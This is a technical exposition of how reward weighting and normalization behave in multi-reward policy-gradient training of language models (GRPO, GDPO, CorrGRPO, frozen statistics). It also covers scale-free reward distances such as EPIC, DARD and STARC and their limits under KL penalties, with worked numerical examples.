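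In the group of A, B, C and D, the correlation is -0.45. The new denominator is the square root of 1 + 1 - 0.89, or 1.05, and the advantages become -2.38, -1.43, 1.43 and 2.38. They are almost twice as large as GRPO's but in the same order, with D still first. Hu and colleagues prove that CorrGRPO preserves this order in general. For each prompt, it changes the length of the reward's gradient but not its direction, so it preserves the raw exchange rate between rewards. It does change how much weight each prompt has relative to the others.

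CorrGRPO also lacks GRPO's invariance to overall reward scale. Multiplying all the rewards by 10 leaves the correlations unchanged and makes the advantages ten times larger. With a single reward, the denominator is 1, and the method reduces to GRPO without division by the standard deviation.

Hu and colleagues trained four coding models on seven rewards, with weights from 0.05 for format to 0.60 for passing every test. The table gives average success rates on four benchmarks.

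| Parameters | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 25.96% | 25.95% | 28.05% |
| 1.5 billion | 35.59% | 35.40% | 36.39% |
| 3 billion | 43.29% | 43.41% | 45.56% |
| 7 billion | 47.28% | 48.88% | 51.49% |

CorrGRPO ranked first at every size, while GDPO clearly beat GRPO only at the largest. CorrGRPO also beat GRPO on tool calling and on most tests of agents that must finish a task while resisting malicious instructions. Each of the agents' two rewards was either 0 or 1, so a mismatch in scale is unlikely to explain the gain on those agent tests. None of these comparisons included a run without division, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the correlations and how much from no longer dividing by the spread of the total reward.

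### Do the weights now mean what they say?

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for developers, states that under GDPO each reward contributes in proportion to its weight. This is true of the normalized rewards. For the raw rewards, Olaleye and colleagues prove that GDPO's updates follow, on each prompt, the sum of

(w_k / sigma_k) × (average of reward k),

where w_k is the chosen weight and sigma_k is the standard deviation of reward k on that prompt under the current policy. (The proof treats the sigmas as constants and leaves out any KL penalty.) The exchange rate between two rewards therefore depends on the ratio of their standard deviations, which differs between prompts and changes as the policy learns.

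Suppose correctness and format have equal weights, the groups are large, and half of a model's answers to a prompt are correct and half have the right format. A point of format then counts as much as a point of correctness. If training raises the format rate to 99% while correctness stays at 50%, the standard deviations are 0.10 for format and 0.50 for correctness. A point of format now counts five times as much, even though only 1% of answers still have the wrong format.

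Small groups limit this effect for rewards of 0 and 1. Olaleye and colleagues point out that in a group of four, the sample standard deviation of such a reward can only be 0, 0.50 or 0.58. If the standard deviation is 0, the reward adds nothing to the sum for that group.

Continuous rewards have no such limit. In one of their experiments, the length reward had a weight of 0.3 and ranged from 0.61 to about 0.76 among responses that earned it. If four equally accurate responses have length rewards of 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.73, the weighted difference between the first and the last is 0.009. Normalization increases that difference to about 0.80. Olaleye and colleagues suggest that GDPO may waste some training on such differences, but they did not test this directly.

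Adding the rewards before normalizing does even worse in this group. Only length varies, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight of 0.3, as it did the bonus's weight in Wang's experiment on household tasks, and the advantages run from -1.34 to 1.34. *Learning When to Think* (2026) describes the same problem for groups of correct answers in a method that slightly discounts the reward for each extra token. It solves this by subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

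Another safeguard is to require a minimum spread. *PersonalPlan* (2026) normalizes a reward only if its standard deviation in the group exceeds a threshold, and otherwise sets it to zero. The constant that most code adds to the denominator is too small to replace this threshold. Olaleye and colleagues, for example, add 0.0001, which barely changes a standard deviation of 0.01.

### Correlated rewards

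Normalizing rewards separately also counts the information they share more than once. If a format reward and a structure reward nearly always agree, adding both roughly doubles the weight on one of them. Bai, Liu and colleagues (*Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, 2026) and Olaleye and colleagues try to correct this by whitening, which transforms the normalized rewards into uncorrelated ones before adding them.

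Whitening can turn a reward into a penalty. Olaleye and colleagues prove that with two rewards weighted a and b, where a is larger, the reward with weight b gets a negative weight once the correlation exceeds

2ab / (a² + b²).

With weights of 1 and 0.3, this threshold is 0.55. In a mathematics experiment with these weights, the correlation between correctness and format started at about 0.98. Answers that were correct but badly formatted received the largest advantages. During training, the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy kept rising.

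### Measuring the spread once

If we measure each reward's standard deviation before training and keep it fixed, the exchange rate between rewards cannot drift. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this reference-frozen normalization in *Quark Medical Alignment*. They compute the statistics from the starting model's responses on a validation set. The method extends to several rewards what OpenAI's early code did for a single reward model. They also clip each normalized reward, for example to between -5 and 5.

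If the frozen standard deviations are 2 for the score and 0.5 for format, one point of format counts as much as four points of score on every prompt throughout training. The developer can account for this ratio when choosing weights. If a reward barely varies on one prompt, those differences stay small after normalization, because the divisor comes from the whole validation set.

Ichihara and colleagues tested normalizing each reward with fixed statistics in their translation task. The model did not sacrifice accuracy for readability, and the results were only slightly worse than MO-GRPO's. They conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than normalizing within each group. But the statistics have to suit the data. In other translation datasets, the rewards had different means and spreads, which made learning unstable.

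Xu and colleagues also started from the frozen scales and adjusted the weights during training so that every reward contributed an equal share of the total. The rewards oscillated, and some collapsed. Formatting improved quickly, so its weight fell. Formatting then got worse, its weight rose again, and the cycle repeated. Physicians found 21 severe errors in this model's answers to 100 hard medical questions, compared with 9 for a version that raised the weights of rewards on which the model was doing badly and lowered those of redundant ones. The comparison shows that equal contributions are a poor target when some skills are much easier to learn than others. It does not show that fixed weights would have done better, because both versions changed their weights during training.

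### When one reward is much easier

Liu and colleagues found a related problem in their mathematics experiments, where staying under 4,000 tokens is easier than solving competition problems. Under both GRPO and GDPO, the models reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. When the researchers lowered the weight on length to 0.75 and 0.5 for the seven-billion-parameter model, the share of overlong AIME responses changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. It rose clearly only at 0.25.

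A calculation with the raw rewards suggests why. Suppose a long attempt at a problem succeeds 60% of the time and a short one 20%. The long attempt earns 0.6 on average, and the short one earns 0.2 plus the weight on length. The short attempt earns more on average at any weight above 0.4, so weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.5 all favor it. At a weight of 1, a short attempt always earns at least as much as a long one, even if it fails.

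The remedy is to give the length reward only when the answer is also correct. In the example, the short attempt's reward is then 0.2 × (1 + weight), which is at most 0.4, and the long attempt is better at every weight tested. On an easier problem, where a short attempt succeeds 45% of the time, the short attempt is better at a weight of 0.5 but not at 0.25.

With this conditional reward, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%, but its share of overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. GRPO's accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, but 29.2% of its responses were overlong. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.25 now steadily increased the share of overlong responses under both methods.

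A condition can also link other goals. Ye and colleagues reward a caption for being well written only if its length is close enough to that of a reference caption.

Making one reward conditional on another makes the two more correlated, which matters if the code then normalizes them separately. In Olaleye and colleagues' tool-calling experiments, every response that earned any accuracy reward also had valid formatting. Once the format reward depended on accuracy, it only indicated whether the accuracy reward was above zero. Adding it put more weight on at least partly correct answers and gave the model no separate information about format.

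## Comparing reward functions when scale matters

A developer can compare two reward models by training a policy on each, but this is slow, and a poor result may come from the reward or from failed training. A good result can also mislead. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) give the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. The trained agent goes to A and looks correct. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least.

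Researchers have developed distances that compare reward functions directly. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that subtracting one reward's values from the other's is a poor measure under the standard objective. By that measure, R and 1000R are far apart even though they rank all policies the same way, and 0.001R and -0.001R are close together even though they rank policies in opposite orders. The main published distances solve this by discarding scale, which becomes a problem when the training objective depends on it.

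### EPIC: remove shaping, then correlate

Gleave and colleagues' distance is called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It starts by replacing each reward with a canonical version that potential shaping cannot affect:

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + gamma × M(s') - M(s) - gamma × (average of M).

Here M(x) is the average reward for leaving state x, with the action and the next state drawn at random from chosen distributions. The last term averages M over the same distribution of states. Raising the potential of state s by 1 lowers both R(s, a, s') and M(s) by 1, and the formula subtracts M(s), so the two changes cancel. The term for s' cancels changes in the potential of s' in the same way, and the last term removes constant shifts.

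For example, a world might have two states, X and Y, where every move into Y earns 1 and every move into X earns 0. We can shape this reward with a gamma of 0.9 and potentials of 0 for X and 10 for Y.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | Canonical version of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| X to X | 0 | 0 | -0.5 |
| X to Y | 1 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Y to X | 0 | -10 | -0.5 |
| Y to Y | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

EPIC then computes the Pearson distance between the canonical rewards, sqrt((1 - rho)/2), where rho is their correlation. The distance runs from 0 for perfectly correlated rewards to 1 for exact opposites. The two rewards in the table have a distance of 0.38 before canonicalization and 0 after it.

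For a single prompt, canonicalization only subtracts a constant, so EPIC depends only on the correlation between the original scores. The next table compares several rewards with the running example's scores of 0, 1 and 2, weighting the three responses equally.

| Other reward | Correlation | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 10, 20 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 2, 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 2, 1, 0 | -1 | 1 |

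The distance depends on the weights, called the coverage distribution. With the reference model's probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 as weights, the distance to 0, 1, 0 falls from 0.71 to 0.51.

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on a simulated point moving along a line, with some pairs of rewards known to be equivalent. EPIC gave these pairs distances below 0.001. An alternative, NPEC, searches for the rescaled and shaped version of one reward that is closest to the other. It gave one equivalent pair a distance of 0.58. Comparing the rewards took 31 hours with NPEC and less than two hours with EPIC.

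Their main validation used a maze in which an agent must get around a wall. They learned rewards with several methods, measured how far each learned reward was from the true reward, and then trained policies on them. They also built a reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward except near one rarely visited spot, where it is higher than at the goal. The test maze has its wall in a different place. In the table, returns closer to zero are better.

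| Reward | Distance, random actions | Distance, random and expert actions | Return, training maze | Return, test maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | -5.2 | -6.6 |
| Regression on reward labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | -5.5 | -6.3 |
| Preference comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | -5.6 | -5.0 |
| Adversarial, states only | 0.572 | 0.404 | -27.3 | -22.7 |
| Adversarial, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.894 | -30.7 | -29.0 |
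| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | -30.4 | -29.1 |

Among the learned rewards, those with small distances from the true reward led to good policies in both mazes. But this depends heavily on coverage. EPIC rated Mirage the closest to the true reward because random actions rarely reach the false goal, yet the policy trained on Mirage was one of the worst.

### DARD and STARC: use the environment

EPIC's averages include moves between every pair of states, even impossible ones. A learned reward has never seen such moves and may score them arbitrarily. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. Their distance, DARD, uses a model of the environment to draw more realistic moves:

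C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + gamma × M(s') - M(s) - gamma × N(s, s').

In DARD, M(x) averages only over next states that the agent could reach from x. N(s, s') is the average reward for moving from a state reachable from s to one reachable from s'. Some of these moves are still impossible, but they are much closer to possible moves than EPIC's are. DARD then takes the Pearson distance, as EPIC does.

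In a task where an agent steers between bouncing balls, the EPIC distance between a well-fitted learned reward and the true one was 0.69, although the policy trained on the learned reward performed well. The DARD distance was 0.03. In a simulated robot-arm task, a reward learned from preferences had a slightly smaller EPIC distance from the true reward than one learned by regression (0.165 against 0.182), but its policy earned much less (32.8 against 82.3). DARD ranked the two rewards correctly, at 0.064 for preferences and 0.050 for regression, though the difference between these distances was a poor guide to the size of the performance gap. Wulfe and colleagues warn that DARD becomes sensitive to noise when all nearby moves earn almost the same reward.

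STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances between reward functions. It is based on Skalse and Abate's theorem that two reward functions rank all policies in a given task the same way if and only if they differ only by potential shaping, positive scaling and redistribution over next states. As an example of redistribution, if an action leads to two states equally often, a reward of 1 for one and 0 for the other is equivalent to a reward of 0.5 for both.

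A STARC distance removes these three differences and then measures what is left:

1. Canonicalize each reward, which removes shaping and redistribution. One way is to replace R(s, a, s') with E[R(s, a, S') - V(s) + gamma × V(S')], where V is the value function of any fixed policy and S' is drawn from the environment.
2. Normalize by dividing the result by its size, for instance the square root of its sum of squares.
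3. Measure the distance between the two normalized rewards.

With a uniformly random policy, the running example's rewards have a value of 1, so canonicalizing gives -1, 0 and 1, and normalizing gives -0.71, 0 and 0.71. The rewards 0, 10 and 20 end up at the same three numbers. The rewards 0, 2 and 1 become -0.71, 0.71 and 0, at a straight-line distance of 1. (This is twice the EPIC distance, because EPIC's formula includes a factor of one half.)

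Skalse and colleagues explain the theorem geometrically. A policy's expected return is the sum, over all possible moves, of the move's reward times the discounted number of times the policy is expected to make it. So we can treat each policy as a point in space and each reward as an arrow, with policies further along the arrow earning more. Two rewards rank the policies the same way if their arrows point in the same direction, ignoring directions in which the points don't differ. STARC distances in effect measure the angle between the arrows. Rescaling a reward changes only the length of its arrow, so the angle stays the same.

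"STARC: A General Framework For Quantifying Differences Between Reward Functions" compared 223 ways of measuring the distance between rewards, using 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation between distance and regret, the return lost by optimizing the wrong reward, was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the corresponding STARC distance. Replacing squares with absolute values in both the normalization and the distance raised the STARC correlation to 0.873.

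Estimates of STARC distances were less precise in a larger task, a simulated robot arm. The estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy was 0.90, when it should have been 0. The order was still sensible, with 1.26 for a reward that added a second target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the true reward's negative.

In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) object that computing value functions can take about as much computation as the training that these distances are meant to avoid. EPIC and DARD take less computation but need data on most conceivable moves. In a grid of 100 cells, an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of at least 10,000 conceivable moves. The paper's own distance, SRRD, adds further averages to the canonicalization step to handle missing moves.

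### What the regret bounds assume

EPIC comes with a guarantee. If we train on reward B when A is the true reward, the loss in A's return is at most

16 × K × size(R_A) × EPIC distance / (1 - gamma),

where K is smaller when the coverage distribution matches the moves that the two optimal policies make. With gamma at 0.9 and K at 1, the loss is at most 160 times the size of the reward times the distance.

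Skalse and colleagues object to measuring the loss against the reward's size. In the two-state example, shaping makes the reward ten times larger by root mean square, so the bound becomes ten times looser although no policy has become better or worse. They measure the loss against the gap between the best and worst achievable returns instead. For any STARC distance d, there is a constant U such that whenever reward 2 ranks policy pi_2 at least as high as pi_1,

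J_1(pi_1) - J_1(pi_2) ≤ U × (max J_1 - min J_1) × d.

They also prove a matching lower bound. If d is above zero, some such pair of policies loses at least a constant times the same product. A small STARC distance is therefore sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss. EPIC has no such lower bound. Gleave and colleagues note that no distance can have one in every environment, because all policies perform equally well if actions have no effect. STARC can have one because it applies to a particular environment.

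In all of these results, J is the expected return, with no KL penalty or entropy bonus, so the distances must ignore scale. R and 10R rank all policies alike, so choosing policies by one never causes a loss under the other, and the lower bound then requires the distance between them to be zero. Skalse and colleagues prove that any two distances satisfying both bounds agree up to constant factors. A distance that depends on scale therefore needs a different definition of loss.

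### Distance zero, different best policies

The rewards 0, 1, 2 and 0, 10, 20 for three responses are at distance zero under EPIC, DARD and STARC. But with a KL penalty and beta at 1, the best policy gives the third response with probability 0.343 under the first reward and more than 0.999 under the second.

We can measure how much this matters by taking 0, 1 and 2 as the true rewards and calculating each policy's penalized score, which is its average reward minus the KL penalty. The highest possible score is 0.77.

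| Reward used in training | EPIC distance | Third response's probability | Shortfall from the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 0 | 0.116 | 0.22 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 0 | 0.343 | 0 |
| 0, 2, 4 | 0 | 0.660 | 0.24 |
| 0, 10, 20 | 0 | over 0.999 | 1.07 |

In the last row, the policy scores -0.30. The untrained reference model scores 0.5, so by this measure training made the policy worse.

The shortfall is always beta × KL(pi || pi*), where pi* is the best policy for the true reward. For a single prompt, this follows from the derivation of the exponential tilt. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves the corresponding identity for multi-step tasks with an entropy bonus.

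STARC's guarantee still partly holds under a KL penalty. The best penalized policy always earns at least as much training reward as the reference model, because otherwise the reference model would score higher on the penalized objective. The bound therefore limits how far training can push the true average reward below the reference model's. If the STARC distance is zero, training cannot lower it at all. But the guarantee does not cover the policy's KL divergence from the reference model.

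Adding rewards causes a similar failure even without a penalty. In the earlier example of a helpful response A and a harmless response B, multiplying the harmlessness scores by 5 leaves each reward at distance zero from its original, but the response with the highest total changes from A to B. The distance between the old and new totals is 1, the maximum, although a Pearson distance between rewards on two responses can only be 0 or 1. A developer who plans to add rewards therefore has to compare the weighted totals, because they can miss the change if they only compare the components one by one.

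### What regularized behavior reveals about a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward from behavior. If an agent without any penalty always gives the third response, we learn only that this response scores highest, so rewards of 0, 1, 2 for the three responses fit as well as 0, 10, 20 or 0, -5, 3.

With an entropy bonus or KL penalty, we can infer much more about the rewards from the policy's behavior. Suppose the best policy chooses the three responses with probabilities 0.279, 0.379 and 0.343, and we know that beta is 1 and the reference probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The second response's odds against the first have risen from 0.5 to 1.36, a factor of e, so its reward is 1 point higher. By the same calculation, the third response's reward is 1 point higher than the second's. The rewards are therefore 0, 1 and 2 plus some constant, and 0, 10 and 20 no longer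 fit.

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, states the general result for tasks of many steps and a temperature of 1. Two rewards have the same best policy under an entropy bonus if and only if, for some function Phi,

R1(s, a) - R2(s, a) = Phi(s) - gamma × E[Phi(next state)].

This is potential shaping, averaged over next states. Kang credits the result to Magnac and Thesmar and to Cao and colleagues. Magnac and Thesmar proved it in 2002 for an economic model in which people choose the option with the highest value plus Gumbel noise. Cao and colleagues proved it in 2021 for entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, which predicts the same choices as the economic model.

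Both directions have short proofs. Adding Phi(s) - gamma × E[Phi(next state)] to the reward raises the soft Q-value of every action in state s by Phi(s). The increase is the same for all actions, so it cancels in the policy. In the other direction, the soft Bellman equations give

R(s, a) = alpha × ln pi(a in s) + V(s) - gamma × E[V(next state)].

If two rewards have the same policy and temperature, the first term is the same for both. The rewards can then differ only through their value functions, and that difference has the form of potential shaping with Phi = V1 - V2.

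Under regularization, scaling the reward can change the best policy. R and 10R share a best policy only if their difference, 9R, is a shaping term, in which case every policy starting from the same state earns the same return and there is nothing to learn. Redistributing reward over next states still leaves the best policy unchanged, because each action's average reward stays the same. Since scaling is no longer harmless, fewer rewards are interchangeable than without regularization.

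Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the result to continuous states and actions in tasks with a fixed number of steps. They add that observed behavior doesn't determine the reward in situations that never occur. Economists often remove the remaining ambiguity by fixing the reward of one action in each state. In a well-known model of bus maintenance, that action is replacing the engine, whose cost is part of the model. Skalse and Abate note that Cao and colleagues also showed how observing the same agent in several environments can narrow down the possible rewards.

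Comparing reward scales requires knowing the temperature. Behavior alone determines only the reward divided by the temperature, R/alpha, so rewards of 0, 1, 2 at a temperature of 1 produce the same behavior as rewards of 0, 10, 20 at a temperature of 10. If we assume a temperature of 1 for a person whose choices have a temperature of 2, the inferred rewards will be half their true size.

### When a scale-free distance is appropriate

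EPIC and STARC suit training without a penalty, the setting they were designed for. They also suit training with a fixed KL budget or an entropy target, because the penalty coefficient then adjusts in proportion to the reward and the best policy stays the same.

A developer who tunes beta after choosing the reward model can also ignore scale. Rewards of 0, 10 and 20 with beta at 10 have the same best policy as rewards of 0, 1 and 2 with beta at 1, so a wide enough search over beta finds the same policies for both. Rescaling can't correct a reward model that scores the wrong response higher, so it is reasonable to measure that error separately from errors in scale.

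This defense fails when the developer keeps beta from an earlier project or uses one beta for several reward models, as Huang and colleagues did with their three summarization models. It also fails for components that the developer will sum with fixed weights.

The distances ignore a scale factor only if all prompts share it. Suppose two prompts each have three responses with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and a second reward multiplies the scores for one prompt by ten. After subtracting each prompt's average, the correlation between the two rewards is 0.77 and the EPIC distance is 0.34. Both rewards favor the same response to each prompt, but they can rank two policies differently if each policy does well on one prompt and badly on the other. GRPO's group normalization would give both rewards the same advantages, so the distance is affected by a difference that GRPO removes. The distance also ignores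 the overall reward scale, which determines how much an ordinary KL penalty matters relative to the reward.

### Comparing R/beta without normalizing

The identifiability result suggests a distance for regularized training that removes shaping and redistribution as STARC does, divides each reward by its own beta or temperature, and omits the normalization. This distance is zero exactly when the two best policies match. Skalse and colleagues included unnormalized distances among their 223, but as baselines, and judged them by unpenalized regret, for which discarding scale is correct. Gleave and colleagues define an unnormalized version of NPEC, then normalize it because it is sensitive to scale. Applying such a distance to R/beta follows from the formulas above, but these papers did not test it.

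Suppose that, for a single prompt, R1/beta1 and R2/beta2 differ by at most delta for every response after a suitable constant is added to one of them. Then the two best policies' probabilities for any response differ by at most a factor of exp(2 × delta). One delta comes from the response's own reward and the other from Z, the total that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a similar bound for many-step tasks in which the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities for a whole run is at most a constant times the difference in weights, divided by beta.

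For small differences, the weak-tilt formula gives a more direct measure. The best policy for R2 is the best policy for R1 tilted by (R2 - R1)/beta, so with a shared beta the shortfall is about

Var(R1 - R2) / (2 beta),

with the variance taken under R1's best policy. For training on 0, 0.1, 0.2 when the true rewards are 0, 1, 2, this gives 0.25, close to the exact 0.22. The variance of the difference plays a similar role in EPIC, except that EPIC first divides each reward by its own standard deviation and so loses the scale.

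The exact shortfall, beta × KL(pi || pi*), can also be used to compare reward functions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour recommend the KL divergence between whole runs for judging how well a learned reward reproduces an expert's behavior. Unlike EPIC, the shortfall depends on which reward we treat as true. Training on rewards of 0, 10, 20 loses 1.07 points when the true rewards are 0, 1, 2, while the reverse mistake loses 7.35 points on the larger scale.

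### Reporting a scale factor, or matching the KL divergence

A simpler option is to keep the scale-free distance and report a scale factor beside it. For rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 0, 10, 20, the distance would be 0 and the factor 10, so the developer would multiply beta by 10. NPEC already produces such a factor when it searches for the nearest rescaled reward to compute its distance. Using the factor to set beta again follows from the derivations and is not a published procedure.

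When the true and available rewards are imperfectly correlated, there are two reasonable factors for rescaling the available reward. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and available rewards of 0, 20 and 10, and the reference model gives each response equally often. Matching the standard deviations means multiplying the available reward by 0.1. Minimizing the variance of the difference between the true and rescaled rewards means multiplying it by 0.05, because that factor is the true reward's standard deviation divided by the available reward's, times their correlation, which is 0.5 here.

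The smaller factor gives the better policy in this case. With beta at 1, the shortfall is 0.27 with the smaller factor and 0.42 after matching the standard deviations. The shortfall is 0.31 without any training, so matching the standard deviation of an unreliable reward can be worse than not using the reward.

Another approach compares the policies that two rewards produce at the same KL divergence from the reference model. Researchers already do this when they plot win rates against KL, as Balashankar and colleagues did for their win-rate rewards. In the running example, if each policy is allowed 0.297 nats, the best policy for rewards 0, 1, 2 has an average reward of 1.06. The best policy for 0, 2, 1 gives the responses with probabilities of 0.245, 0.661 and 0.095, and averages 0.85 under the first reward. The reference model averages 0.5 under that reward, so training on the wrong order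 loses more than a third of the possible gain. Rescaling either training reward changes none of these results.

A developer can make this comparison without training by sampling responses from the reference model, weighting each by exp(R/beta), and adjusting beta until the weighted distribution has the chosen divergence. This follows from the exponential tilt, but it is practical only at small divergences, because a few rare high-scoring responses dominate the weights as divergence grows. Matching KL also doesn't address what a given beta will do, so it complements a scale factor instead of replacing it.

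### Ranking accuracy and reward variance

Benchmarks for language-model reward models usually measure ranking accuracy, which is how often the model scores the better response higher. Ranking accuracy discards more information than EPIC does, because any increasing transformation, even a nonlinear one, leaves it unchanged. For three responses, scores of 0, 1, 2 and 0, 1, 100 have the same ranking accuracy, but the EPIC distance between them is 0.25. They also imply different choices under uncertainty. An even chance of the first or third response is worth the same as getting the second for certain under 0, 1, 2, but 50 times as much under 0, 1, 100.

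*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al., 2025) proves that if a reward model gives a policy's likely responses nearly equal scores, the training objective is almost flat around that policy, so training is slow however accurately the reward model ranks responses. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore train a policy less effectively than a less accurate one whose scores vary more. The variance of the scores also depends on which responses the policy tends to give, so the best reward model for one language model may not be the best for another.

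A single prompt with a separate adjustable parameter for each response shows why. The policy is a softmax of these parameters, and the slope of the average reward in the direction of response y is

pi(y) × (R(y) - average reward).

The length of the whole gradient is at most the standard deviation of the rewards under the policy. Scores of 0, 0.01 and 0.02 have a standard deviation of 0.007 under the running example's reference model, so the gradient there cannot be longer than 0.007.

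A KL penalty produces a related effect on the best policy, regardless of how fast training is. Suppose the true rewards are 0, 1 and 2 and beta is 1. A reward model with scores of 0, 0.01 and 0.02 ranks all three pairs correctly, but the best policy under it has an average true reward of 0.50, the same as the untrained model's to two decimal places. A reward model with scores of 0, 2 and 1 ranks one of the three pairs wrongly, but the best policy under it averages 0.89.

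Multiplying the accurate model's scores by 100 would raise its average to 1.06, so its weakness in this example is only a matter of scale. A single multiplier is not enough if the scores vary widely on some prompts and barely at all on others. Dividing each prompt's scores by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, would equalize the spread across prompts, but it could also magnify noise, as described earlier.
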